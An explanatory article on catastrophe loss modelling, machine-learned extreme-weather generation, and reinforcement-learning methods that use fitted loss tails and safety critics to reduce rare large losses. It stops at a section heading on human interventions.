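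The *average annual loss* is the sum of each rate multiplied by its loss, Σλᵢxᵢ = 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. An insurer that charged only $6m a year would break even on average, but it would earn nothing for taking the risk of a $2bn loss. Insurers therefore add a loading. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance*, use several pricing rules, including

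premium = average payout + ρ × standard deviation of the payout.

If the hurricanes strike independently and at constant rates, the variance of the annual loss is Σλᵢxᵢ² = 200 + 800 + 4,000 = 5,000, and the standard deviation is about 71. With ρ = 10%, the premium is 6 + 7.1, or about $13m. The largest loss would still equal about 150 years of premiums at that price.

A 50-year record may contain none of these events. The three rates add up to 0.026 a year, so the chance of 50 years without an event is e^(−0.026 × 50), or 27%. In that case, an insurer that set prices from its own claims would conclude that the cover costs nothing to provide.

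The price also depends heavily on the rate of the $2bn hurricane, which is the hardest rate to check. That hurricane contributes a third of the average loss but four-fifths of the variance. If its rate were 0.003 a year instead of 0.001, the average annual loss would be $10m and the premium about $21m. Fifty years of records would barely help to tell these rates apart, because they would contain no such hurricane 95% of the time at the lower rate and 86% of the time at the higher one.

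The last two columns of the table give the *exceedance probability curve*, which shows the chance that the annual loss reaches or exceeds each amount. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) derives it by sorting the events from largest loss to smallest, multiplying together the chances that each event down to a given loss does not happen, and subtracting the result from 1. The chance of a loss of at least 2,000 is 0.001. The chance of at least 400 is 1 − 0.999 × 0.995, or about 0.006, and the chance of at least 100 is 1 − 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.98, or about 0.026. The return period is 1 divided by this chance.

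This calculation ignores years with two hurricanes, which occur only about once in 3,000 years in this example. Such years matter more elsewhere. According to Verisk's *Through the Eye of the Storm*, four major hurricanes struck Florida within six weeks in 2004. Modellers therefore draw two curves. Reinsurers need the *occurrence* curve, for the largest single loss in a year, to price contracts that pay per event. They need the *aggregate* curve, for the year's total loss, to price contracts that pay when that total passes a limit.

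The 200-year loss in the example is 400, because the chance of a loss above 100 is more than 0.5% and the chance of one above 400 is less. Doubling the rate of the largest hurricane would not change this figure, but it would raise the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years, the CVaR, from 720 to 1,040.

### How Hurricane Andrew changed insurers' minds

For several years after the first hurricane models appeared, few insurers trusted them. Insurers judged the risk of natural disasters mostly by rules of thumb, according to Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997). Their most expensive hurricane had been Hugo in 1989, which cost them $4bn.

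On 24 August 1992, Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami. Applied Insurance Research (AIR), a firm Karen Clark had founded in 1987 to build catastrophe models, ran the storm through its model and faxed its clients a loss estimate of $13bn. An AIR executive told Business Insurance (2012) that clients' reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage". In Insurance Journal's *The Phones Started Ringing Right Away* (2022), Clark recalls that one client bet her five pounds that losses would not exceed $6bn. They came to $15.5bn. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) gives counts of insurer failures ranging from at least 11 to at least 16.

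Clark later told Business Insurance that insurers had thought the worst possible loss was about $7bn, while the first hurricane model showed losses of up to $60bn. Within months of Hurricane Andrew, Clark (1992) argued in *Hurricane Andrew’s Message to Insurers* that the storm was far from the "Big One" and should not have surprised anyone. She estimated that a landfall about 50 miles further north would have hit Miami and cost insurers about $60bn. New reinsurers in Bermuda adopted the models after the storm, and the rest of the industry followed.

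AIR's estimate was 16% too low, which was impressive for a storm that cost nearly four times as much as any before it. But AIR made the estimate after landfall, when it already knew where Andrew had struck and how strong it was. The result was therefore good evidence for the model's wind, exposure and damage calculations, but it provided almost no evidence about how often such storms occur, which also affects prices.

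### What the models missed: Katrina and Tohoku

The models did not properly cover the way Hurricane Katrina caused damage in 2005. The storm weakened before it reached Louisiana, and many people thought New Orleans had escaped the worst. Then the levees failed and about 80% of the city flooded. Verisk, which now owns AIR, reports that standard models could not easily represent the levees and nearby Lake Pontchartrain.

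A flood scientist whom AIR had hired four months earlier improvised an estimate of the water's depth by tracing the flooded area on aerial photographs and comparing it with maps of ground height. According to Verisk, this took about a week and gave a loss estimate within 5% of the figure that the industry's claims service eventually published. If so, AIR could estimate the damage well once it knew where the water was. The model's main fault was that it left out the failure of the levees.

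Katrina also revealed smaller errors in other modules. Some insurers had entered riverboat casinos under the wrong building type, which distorted their modelled losses. Repair costs rose more than the models allowed for because so many owners needed builders at once. The models had also linked claims for lost income to physical damage, but hotels with little damage made such claims because they stayed closed for long periods while the whole region was shut down.

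A catastrophe model can also fail because its event set leaves out a possible disaster, as the 2011 Tohoku earthquake showed. The earthquake had about 45 times the seismic moment of a magnitude 8, the largest that seismologists had expected there. An event set that stopped at magnitude 8 gave an earthquake this large a rate of zero, and better vulnerability curves could not have corrected that. Such a set would also have understated the tsunami, since a larger rupture moves more of the seabed.

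A simulation can therefore include an event with a new cause only if a modeller has thought of the cause and chosen a rate for it. A car company could simulate a brake fault in the same way, but if the fault had never happened, the modeller would have to choose its rate largely by judgement.

### Why nobody can check the 200-year loss

Modellers can test many parts of a catastrophe model separately. They can compare damage curves with insurance claims, the number of simulated landfalls with the number on record, and simulated gusts with weather-station readings, after correcting for instrument height. But Oasis LMF notes that data for such checks exist only for the more frequent events, so users have to rely on expert judgement for rare ones.

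European capital rules use the 200-year loss. An estimate of it depends on all the modules, and there is almost no data on losses that large. Estimating the rate of larger losses to within 20% would require observing 96 of them, which would take about 19,200 years. Buildings and probably the climate would change long before then.

The ranges reported with model results can understate the uncertainty. Latchman gives an example in which the 250-year loss averages $10m, with a 90% range of $7m to $19m. That range reflects only how differently similar buildings respond to the same wind, not possible errors in the model's storm rates or damage curves. The simulation also adds random error. In a 10,000-year event set, only 40 years have losses at or above the 250-year level, and another set from the same program could easily have 34 or 46 years at or above that loss.

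Poor data on buildings add uncertainty that the results do not show. The Lloyd's Market Association warns that models fill in missing details with estimates and then run as if those estimates were certain. An error in a building's recorded distance from the coast can change the modelled loss from zero to total.

Comparing rival models gives some idea of the true uncertainty. Insurance Journal reports estimates of what Andrew would cost insurers if it followed the same track today. Two of the largest modelling firms, RMS and Verisk, put the loss at about $100bn, while Clark's second company, Karen Clark & Company, puts it at $70bn. All three are estimating the same storm, so the gap must come from how they model local winds, buildings and repair costs, not from different hurricane rates.

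The models' hurricane rates also differ. In 2013, AIR estimated near-term rates from past years when the Atlantic was unusually warm. RMS combined several academic forecasts, giving more weight to those that had best matched the previous five years. Few hurricanes make landfall in five years, so this is a weak test of which forecast is best. Even if two models agreed, both could be wrong, because they rely on much the same history.

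Insurers have responded with crude precautions. Clark told Insurance Journal that reinsurers had begun multiplying the models' loss estimates by their own adjustment factors. The Lloyd's Market Association advises insurers to track the total value they insure in each area. This total doesn't measure how likely a loss is, but errors in storm models can't affect it.

### Generating extreme weather with machine learning

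Event sets such as STORM describe each storm with a few numbers, including its position, pressure and size. Machine-learned weather models can now generate whole weather maps quickly enough to produce thousands of alternative histories. *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026), for example, contains 7,424 alternative tracks for a single hurricane, Dora in 2023. But most random variations of a storm are unremarkable, so several research groups have looked for ways to steer simulations towards extremes.

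**Altering real hurricanes.** Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes in the weather that would have turned an ordinary hurricane into a disaster. Their target was a storm like Sandy, which in 2012 turned sharply west and hit the US East Coast. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a neural network. The computer can calculate how a small change to any of its starting conditions would affect the forecast, and this makes *gradient descent* possible. The search adjusts the starting conditions slightly, runs the forecast again and repeats this 1,000 times. Each adjustment aims to reduce

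J = (forecast − target)² + αᵢ × (change in starting conditions) + αₜ × (change in the first hour).

The first term compares the forecast with a target of very low pressure near where Sandy came ashore. The second keeps the starting weather close to what happened, and the third suppresses unrealistic noise.

Hurricane Fiona (2022) moved north to Canada. In the ordinary forecast, its central pressure fell to 976 hectopascals (hPa). When the weather two days earlier was altered, the simulated storm turned west and reached 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940 hPa. The method also turned four other hurricanes into Sandy-like storms, with pressures of 922 to 936 hPa. However, the strength of these storms depends on αᵢ, whose value Hakim and Agrawal say is arbitrary. For Fiona, multiplying αᵢ by five gave 940 hPa, and setting it to zero gave 896 hPa.

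The method gives no probability for the storms it finds. Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts of Fiona with random changes to the starting temperatures, and none came close to the altered storm. By the rule of three, the chance that such random changes would produce it is probably below 0.3%, but it could be millions of times smaller. The forecasts used a grid with points about 300 km apart, too coarse to show the core of a hurricane. Finer versions of the model gave slightly weaker storms, of 927 and 929 hPa. An insurer could use these storms to test whether it would survive them, but could not add them to an event set without a rate from another source.

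**Generating complete rainstorms.** In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a model called StormGen on 268 of the 389 storms in a decade of hourly rainfall data from southeast Texas. StormGen takes the first six hours of a real storm and a description of what should follow, such as its duration and peak rainfall. It generates all the remaining hours at once with a *diffusion model*, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data. It can generate many possible endings to the same storm.

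Peak river flow depends on when and where rain falls, as well as on the total. Tsao and colleagues scaled 39 historical rainfall patterns to the same total of 429 mm in 24 hours and ran them through a simple flood model. The middle 80% of peak river flows ranged from about 4,100 to 10,100 cubic metres per second.

The main test measured what share of the most severe 2% of reference storms had a close match in each catalogue. StormGen's catalogue matched 45%. An equally large catalogue of real storms matched 33%, though the difference was within the margin of error. A standard method that moves observed storms to new locations matched only 3%.

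For a harder test, Tsao and colleagues removed the 96 most extreme storm periods from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey (2017). They then prompted StormGen to generate extreme storms, giving it the early rainfall of each missing storm but not its duration or intensity. In a typical case, 34% of the generated storms came within a factor of 1.25 of the missing storm's duration and intensity. For Harvey, they used one hour of rain to generate 64 continuations. Across these, the median rainfall over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours was 268 mm, with a one-in-ten chance of more than about 460 mm. The reference figure was 168 mm.

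StormGen can therefore produce storms outside its training data, but they tend to be too long and too wet. Tsao and colleagues warn that the storms' frequency and size need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return levels. Counting each generated storm as a real one would overstate the risk.

**Sampling rare heat waves with known weights.** *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing probabilities with a method called AI+RES, which uses two models. One is PlaSim, a simplified climate model based on physics. The other is an *emulator*, a neural network trained on 100 years of PlaSim's output to imitate it while running much faster.

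The program starts 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July to look for extreme heat over France or the US Midwest in the first week of August. Every five simulated days, the emulator makes 100 quick forecasts from each simulation. In later rounds, the program copies simulations that seem to be heading for a heat wave and stops some of the others. It perturbs the copies slightly so that they develop differently.

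This copying makes heat waves far too common, so each simulation is given a weight to correct for it. Suppose 40 of the final 400 simulations exceed some temperature, and each has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated chance of exceeding it is 40/400 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000 a year.

PlaSim takes little enough computing that Lancelin and colleagues could run it 50,000 times without steering and check the AI+RES estimates against the results. AI+RES gave accurate return periods of up to 50,000 years, while an ordinary set of 400 simulations was accurate only to about 50 years. Fitting a GPD to sets of 400 ordinary simulations gave a range of estimates that included the right answer, but for return periods of around 10,000 years that range was up to four times as wide as that of AI+RES. For events that rare, AI+RES produced examples more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. The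 gain in the precision of the probabilities was smaller for France, between about 10 and 25 times.

The emulator could not have done this alone. When Lancelin and colleagues used it to generate 50,000 summers, its return periods were wrong even for heat waves expected every few decades. AI+RES works because the emulator is used only to choose which simulations to continue, while PlaSim produces every heat wave that enters the estimate. The results also depend on how those simulations are chosen. An older version of the method, which copied the simulations that were already hottest, stopped finding more intense heat waves beyond a return period of about 100 years. Its curve levelled off, falsely suggesting an upper limit on heat wave intensity.

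These probabilities are accurate for PlaSim's climate. Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely PlaSim's rare heat waves match real ones, so an event that happens once in 50,000 years in PlaSim could be much more common in France, or impossible there.

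## Training agents on a fitted tail

A learning agent can use the same kind of tail estimates as an insurer to adjust its policy and lower its CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases. Four recent algorithms train agents using a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) fitted to larger losses. In tests, the algorithms mostly reduced large losses or rule-breaking, but the training data already contained the kind of loss the agents were supposed to avoid.

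### Why most episodes go to waste

A *policy gradient* method runs a batch of N episodes, estimates how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would affect the objective, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. When the objective is the CVaR at level α, the standard estimate of the gradient is

1/[(1 − α)N] × Σ (Lᵢ − q(α)) × ∇ log P(actions in episode i).

The sum covers only the episodes whose loss Lᵢ is at least the quantile q(α). Moving the parameters in the direction of the last factor would make that episode's actions more likely. The agent updates its parameters in the opposite direction, so the actions that led to the worst losses become less likely.

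At the 99.9% level, the agent learns from only one episode in a thousand, so a batch of 2,000 provides two. Deo and Murthy (2023) note in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* that the number of samples needed at level α grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α). Moving from the 99% level to the 99.9% level therefore takes about ten times as many episodes.

The discarded episodes include the most successful ones, so the agent cannot learn from the good actions in them. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success". The gradient can also vanish. Suppose crashes are the only source of loss, each produces a loss of exactly 1,000, and more than 0.1% of episodes end in one. Then q(α) is 1,000, Lᵢ − q(α) is zero for every remaining episode, and the agent gets no signal to avoid crashing.

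Some remedies work without a fitted tail. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but counts any loss below a cap as equal to the cap. With a cap of 10, losses of 1, 3 and 50 become 10, 10 and 50. The agent then minimises the ordinary average of these numbers, so an episode with a small loss still provides evidence that its actions kept the loss below 10. Mead and colleagues prove that this produces the policy with the lowest CVaR if the cap equals that policy's q(α). Nobody knows that value in advance, so after each update they move the cap partway towards the current policy's quantile. This makes better use of the batch, but the batch still contains no information about losses larger than any in it.

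### How lesser losses can inform the update

A fitted GPD lets the agent learn about the worst 0.1% of episodes from a larger group of high-loss episodes. If the threshold is at the 95th percentile, a batch of 2,000 episodes has 100 losses above it. All 100 affect the estimates of ξ and σ, and therefore the estimated CVaR. The agent can lower that estimate by changing its policy to make those losses smaller or less spread out.

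For heavy-tailed losses, Deo and Murthy (2020), in *Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives*, give a simple formula for the effect on the gradient. If β is the worst fraction of interest and β₀ is a larger fraction with enough data, then

gradient of CVaR at β ≈ (β₀/β)^ξ × gradient of CVaR at β₀.

With ξ = 0.3, the gradient for the worst 0.1% is about twice the gradient for the worst 1%, because 10^0.3 ≈ 2. The two gradients point in the same direction, so a change to the agent that reduces the worst 1% of losses should also reduce the worst 0.1%.

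This relies on the tail being *self-similar*, meaning that the most extreme losses resemble larger versions of the lesser ones. If a car's worst 1% of trips involve skidding in rain and its worst 0.1% involve skidding in heavier rain, slowing down in rain helps with both. If the worst 0.1% involve brake failures instead, the car still learns from the formula to slow down in rain, but not to have its brakes checked.

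### EVAC: a fitted tail inside the critic

Many reinforcement-learning agents include a *critic*, a neural network that predicts future reward from a state and an action. A *distributional* critic predicts the whole distribution of future reward by learning its quantiles. The extreme quantiles are the hardest to learn because few samples fall near them. Somayaji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, replace that part of the critic's distribution with a GPD. Their algorithm, EVAC, treats negative reward as loss and repeats these steps:

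1. Take a recorded step, and find the action that the policy would choose in the next state.
2. With probability 0.96, draw a future loss from the critic's quantiles below the 96th percentile. Otherwise, draw an excess from the GPD and add it to the 96th percentile.
3. Discount this loss, add the loss from the recorded step, and train the critic towards the total.
4. Draw samples from the critic's own top 4%, and fit the GPD to their excesses by maximum likelihood. Each state and action has its own ξ and σ.
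5. Adjust the policy to reduce the average of the worst 5% of the predicted losses.

Step 4 fits the GPD to the critic's predictions, whereas an insurer fits one to losses that happened. If the critic has never trained on some kind of loss, the top 4% of its predictions will not include that kind of loss.

Somayaji and colleagues tested EVAC on simulated robots that were randomly penalised for risky behaviour. A running robot called HalfCheetah, for example, could lose 50 points at any step where its speed was above 2.5. They compared EVAC with three other risk-averse algorithms and trained five agents with each.

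| Task | Chance of penalty per risky step | Risky share of steps, EVAC | Risky share of steps, other algorithms | Reward, EVAC | Best reward, other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5% | 2.9% | 17–41% | 1,502 | 1,522 |
| Hopper | 5% | 3.7% | 11–56% | 257 | 374 |
| Walker2d | 5% | 3.0% | 15–20% | 173 | 588 |
| Navigation, one large hazard | 5% | 0% | 11–18% | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, several small hazards | 3% | 2.6% | 13–22% | 5.6 | 5.5 |

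EVAC's agents took far fewer risky steps in every task, but in two tasks they earned much less reward than the best alternative.

However, these penalties were not rare. In conference slides, Somayaji and colleagues call a 5% chance of a penalty "extreme rare risk", but that chance applies to each risky step. A robot that runs too fast for 100 steps has a 99.4% chance of at least one penalty. Training on HalfCheetah lasted 100,000 steps, so an agent that spent a tenth of them above the speed limit would have received about 500 penalties.

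Somayaji and colleagues also varied the chance of a penalty on HalfCheetah. EVAC's agents spent 1.1% of their steps above the speed limit when the chance was 10%, 2.9% when it was 5%, and 6.4% when it was 3%. The only other method in this test spent 30% of its steps above the limit when the chance was 3%. The trend in EVAC's results is uncertain, because each setting had only three agents and the standard deviation was 5 percentage points when the chance was 3%. Nobody tested EVAC with a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

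The choice of threshold mattered even more. Lowering it from the 96th to the 90th percentile raised the share of risky steps from 2.9% to 35%. Somayaji and colleagues attribute this to the GPD fitting better above a higher threshold, as the theory predicts. Yet the agents with the lower threshold had a better (higher) CVaR, 184 against 157. The paper defines this CVaR using the critic's predicted distribution, so a high score may reflect overly optimistic predictions.

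Somayaji and colleagues tested each critic by running its trained agent repeatedly from the same starting state and comparing the actual rewards with the critic's predictions. The average gap between matching quantiles on HalfCheetah was 15 points for EVAC and 38 to 58 for the other algorithms, and on Hopper it was 0.6 for EVAC and 29 to 87 for the others. This is good evidence that EVAC's predictions were more accurate overall. But each critic predicted the results of its own agent's policy, and rewards are easier to predict for an agent that rarely risks a penalty. The measure also averages over all quantiles, so it is weak evidence about accuracy in the far tail.

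The paper also offers a proof that the GPD reduces the variance of estimated quantiles. With a threshold at the 96th percentile, its formulas give a 33-fold reduction for the 99th percentile. But the formulas assume that the threshold is known exactly and that both methods have the same number of samples, although only 4% of samples lie above the threshold. Allowing for that leaves a reduction of about a quarter. Any larger gain must come from assuming that the tail is a GPD.

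### POTPG: fitting the losses themselves

Davar and colleagues fit the GPD to total losses from simulated episodes, which is closer to what insurers do. At each update, their peaks-over-threshold policy gradient algorithm (POTPG) runs a batch of episodes, chooses a threshold, fits a GPD and calculates the CVaR. It then changes one policy parameter slightly, runs another batch and calculates the CVaR again. It estimates the slope for that parameter by *finite differences*, dividing the difference between the two CVaRs by the size of the change.

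To reduce noise in the slope, both batches use the same random numbers and the same threshold. With the same random numbers, a storm or market crash that appears in one batch also appears in the other. The program chooses the threshold by testing 20 candidates between the 79th and 98th percentiles for goodness of fit, using a procedure from *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021). If no candidate is acceptable, it uses the ordinary average of the worst losses instead.

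Davar and colleagues first tested POTPG on losses drawn from a GPD whose scale depended on a single policy parameter. They used the 99.8% level and batches of 2,000, so the ordinary method had four losses per batch to learn from. POTPG approached the best policy faster, and its advantage grew as ξ rose from 0.4 to 0.8. They acknowledge that this was an ideal case, because a GPD describes such losses exactly.

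Their second test was a finance problem in which a bank has sold a *call option*, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. If the share price rises above the fixed price, the bank must pay the difference. The bank can *hedge*, or offset this risk, by holding shares, but the number of shares it needs changes as the price moves. Buying other options reduces these changes, but in the test they were expensive. The policy was a single number, the fraction of these changes to remove by buying options.

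Because there was only one parameter, the researchers could find its best value by brute force. They simulated a million price paths for each of several values and found that the best fraction was about 0.60, with an average loss of 40.4 in the worst 0.1% of cases. They then ran each algorithm 100 times, with either 1,000 or 10,000 paths per batch. POTPG had much smaller errors than the ordinary method, especially with 1,000 paths, because the ordinary method's CVaR estimate then depends on only the one or two worst paths. Neither method converged to the true optimum, and Davar and colleagues attribute this to bias in finite samples.

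### From one parameter to a neural network

Finite differences require an extra batch for every parameter, which is practical for one parameter but not for a neural network. In October 2026, Pérez Mendoza and Godin published a version that uses *automatic differentiation* instead. The computer tracks how each loss depends on every parameter and calculates all the slopes from a single batch. With finite differences, their hedging network of about 9,900 parameters would have required as many extra batches for each update.

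Their program chooses a new threshold for each batch but holds it fixed while calculating the gradients. If no threshold passes, it uses the empirical CVaR, as POTPG does. It also keeps ξ between 0 and ½, the upper limit for the method of moments, so it will understate any tail with a larger ξ.

The new hedging problem involved a share priced at 100 and an option to buy it at 140 after 63 trading days. The simulated price usually moved in small steps but occasionally jumped, typically by about 50%. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained one network on the empirical 99.9% CVaR and an otherwise identical one on the fitted tail. They tested both on 100,000 new price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of markets in which the option's payout was largest. In the table, a positive hedging error is a loss.

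| Hedging error | All markets, empirical CVaR | All markets, fitted tail | Extreme markets, empirical CVaR | Extreme markets, fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted tail cut the mean loss in extreme markets by 43% but made almost no difference to the mean loss over all markets. It also did not clearly improve the quantity that both networks were trained to minimise. This is possible because the markets with the largest payouts are not necessarily those with the largest hedging errors. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the result for extreme markets does not show an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison of four training runs for each method, the fitted tail lowered the CVaR faster over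 the first 15 or so passes through the data and gave more consistent results. After about 20 passes, the two methods had similar CVaRs.

They also repeated the training with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 paths. The fitted tail did better in extreme markets every time, but neither method improved steadily with more paths. This is puzzling if the fitted tail works by making up for scarce data, because its advantage should then shrink as the number of paths that determine the empirical CVaR rises from 50 to 400. The advantage may instead come partly from giving weight to lesser losses, which changes what the network learns even when extreme losses are plentiful.

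Every kind of event in the evaluation also appeared in both networks' training. The simulator produced jumps at an average rate of one per ten years, so about 2.5% of the 63-day paths contained one, and even the smallest training set would have had more than 1,000 such paths. Without jumps, the price would end above 140 in only about one path in 3,000, so almost all the large payouts come from jumps. A harder test would include jumps only in the evaluation. The agent would then have to extrapolate from ordinary price movements to an event with a different cause, and a fitted tail gives it no way to do that.

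### EVO: using the tail to set a safety margin

The three algorithms so far try to make the worst losses smaller. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a fitted tail to enforce a limit instead. An agent can meet the usual limit on average cumulative cost, which is 25 in their main experiments, while many of its episodes exceed it. Their algorithm, EVO, adds a margin:

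average cost + (σ/ξ)[(1 − p)^(−ξ) − 1] ≤ 25.

The second term, the margin, is a quantile of the GPD fitted to costs above the average, and p sets how extreme that quantile is. If σ is 5, ξ is 0.1 and p is 0.9, the margin is about 13, so the average cost must stay below about 12. EVO also stores past experience and replays samples with unusually high costs or rewards more often.

Gao and colleagues tested EVO on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments with hazards, and on four MuJoCo tasks in which robots had to obey a speed limit. They trained for 10 million steps with each of six random seeds. In the navigation tasks, EVO quickly brought the average cost below the cost limit and kept it there. In the speed tasks, the average cost stayed below the cost limit throughout. EVO's rewards were similar to those of CPO, a standard algorithm that limits only the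 average cost. On a score that divides reward by the rate of violations, EVO came first in seven of the eight tasks and a close second in the other. Fitting the GPDs took less than ten seconds of a 12-hour training run.

The paper describes EVO as a "zero-constraint violation method", but its guarantee concerns the expected cost and its training curves show average costs, so single episodes could still exceed the cost limit. The costs are also unlike catastrophes. In the speed tasks, each step above the speed limit adds a cost of 1, so an extreme total comes from many small violations rather than one disastrous step.

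EVO's threshold is the average cost, which is much lower than the theory requires, since a large share of ordinary episodes cost more than that. To support this choice, Gao and colleagues fitted both a GPD and a normal distribution to training data from several tasks. The GPD was closer by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure, the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative probabilities. But a normal distribution fits skewed data poorly, so the comparison is a weak test, and a small gap in probability can be a large relative error in the far tail. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the GPD may fit poorly when extreme costs are not much larger than ordinary ones, and suggest transforming the data to increase the differences.

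The samples were also small. EVO used 20 in the main comparison, and Gao and colleagues tried between 10 and 100. In one task, 10 samples kept the cost within the limit, but another task needed more than 20 to do so consistently. This shows that training can work with a rough estimate, but not that the estimate is accurate. With 20 excesses and a true ξ of 0.3, the standard error of ξ is about 0.29, so one could hardly tell an exponential tail from one with infinite variance.

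Gao and colleagues also removed parts of EVO to see what each contributed. With a constant quantile in place of the fitted tail, EVO still kept costs within the limit but earned less reward. Removing the extra replay of extreme samples also worsened performance. The fitted tail therefore seems to help keep EVO's margin from being needlessly large, though a badly calibrated estimate could also do that.

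For rare catastrophes, EVO's main weakness is how it adjusts the margin. The program raises p when the average cost is above 25 and lowers it when the average is below 25. If the average stays low for long enough, p can reach zero, which removes the margin and leaves only the ordinary limit on the average. A rare catastrophe adds so little to the average that it would barely slow the fall in p.

None of the four algorithms was tested with the worst kind of loss kept out of training, as the rainstorm generator StormGen was when Hurricane Harvey was removed from its data. The experiments on the four algorithms show that a fitted tail can help an agent learn more from a few severe losses. Whether it can prepare an agent for a loss several times larger than any in its training remains untested.

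### The tail moves when the policy changes

An agent changes the distribution of its own losses when it updates its policy, whereas an insurer can refit its loss curve without affecting the hurricanes. Suppose a car's worst losses come from skidding in rain, and training teaches it to slow down. Its remaining large losses might then come mostly from other drivers rear-ending it. If these losses have a different ξ, the old fit no longer applies.

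POTPG and its neural-network successor handle this by simulating new episodes and choosing a new threshold at every update. In its first test, POTPG used 2 million episodes to set one parameter, with two batches of 2,000 episodes for each of 500 updates. About 4,000 of those episodes would have been among the worst 0.2% for the policy at the time. The fitted tail made each update less noisy, but the agent still experienced extreme losses, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road.

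Refitting also makes the objective unstable, because the selected threshold can change abruptly between updates and the program can switch between the fitted tail and the empirical CVaR. Pérez Mendoza and Godin prove that their slopes are exact for the fitted estimate while the threshold is fixed, but they note that the slopes may still be inaccurate for the true CVaR. Their proof that the estimated CVaR approaches the true one assumes a fixed policy and excesses that follow a GPD exactly. Somayaji and colleagues also assume a fixed policy when they prove that EVAC's critic converges.

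EVO reuses samples from earlier policies, partly because extreme costs become scarcer as the agent improves. To correct for the change in policy, it multiplies each old cost by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. Gao and colleagues show that adding these samples makes the GPD's estimates less variable. But this correction suits averages, not tails. If an old episode cost 40 and the new policy is half as likely to take the action, EVO records a cost of 20. Under the new policy, such an episode would still cost 40 but would happen half as often. To preserve the tail, EVO would have to keep the cost at 40 and halve the sample's weight.

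Sampling dangerous scenarios more often does not avoid the problem. Deo and Murthy point out that the best scenarios to sample depend on the decision being evaluated, so the program must choose them again as the decision changes. Training also tends to favour policies whose risk the estimate happens to understate, which is known as the optimiser's curse.

An update can even introduce a kind of loss that no earlier policy could have caused. Suppose a delivery robot has always stayed on the pavement, and its worst losses have been falls and damaged parcels. If it then learns to save time by crossing a busy road, a GPD fitted to its past losses contains no information about being hit by a car.

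## Learning to predict danger from simulated failures

In a simulator, cars can hit a delivery robot thousands of times without harm. Engineers can use those collisions to train a risk estimator, which the robot consults on real streets before each action. They can also use the simulator to test a finished robot by searching for its rare failures and estimating how often they happen. Both uses have produced large measured gains, but only for kinds of failure that the agent, or an earlier version of it, could experience during training or testing.

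### How a safety critic works

A *safety critic* is a risk estimator that predicts the chance of future failure from a state s and an action a. Its training data are recorded steps, each with a label I(s) that is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise. In the version that Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning to be Safe*, the critic's score should satisfy

Q(s, a) = I(s) + γ × [1 − I(s)] × E[Q(s′, a′)].

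Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would choose there, and E is the average over everything that could happen next. A failure state scores 1. Otherwise the score is the average score one step later, multiplied by a discount γ.

Suppose a walking robot steps onto ice. One time in ten it falls at once, and otherwise it reaches ground where its score is 0.02. With γ = 1, the step scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118. Training spreads the effect of each fall backwards in this way, first to the step before it and then to earlier steps, so the critic can learn to recognise danger well before the fall.

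The agent uses the critic to score each candidate action and rules out any that score above a limit ε. It chooses among the rest with the same relative probabilities as usual. With a limit of 0.1, the robot would not step on to the ice. If every candidate scores above the limit, the agent takes the one with the lowest score.

### Intrinsic fear: remembering past catastrophes

One early risk estimator addressed forgetting. An agent that learns to avoid a catastrophe stops generating examples of it, and later training can then erase what it learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a game in which the agent earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill but falls off if it goes past the top. A standard algorithm quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it came to always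 walk uphill and fell off again.

Their remedy was a second network, the *fear model* F, which estimates the chance that a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps. After each catastrophe, the program adds the last k states to a danger store and earlier states to a safe store. It trains F on equal numbers of states from the two stores and subtracts λF(s′) from the agent's estimate of future reward, where s′ is the next state and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

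On the hill, with k = 5, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, five steps of warning came too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues used k = 20. In the Atari video game Asteroids, agents with a fear model lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest they scored higher while losing lives about as often as agents without one. This can happen because the fear model only adds a penalty for danger, which enough reward can outweigh.

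Training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states helps the network learn about rare events, but it also makes the network overestimate the probability of danger. If only one state in 1,000 is really dangerous, an output of 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 0.9%. This matters little for a penalty whose strength the designers tune by hand, but it would matter a great deal if the agent had to keep its risk below a stated limit.

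### Learning from human interventions

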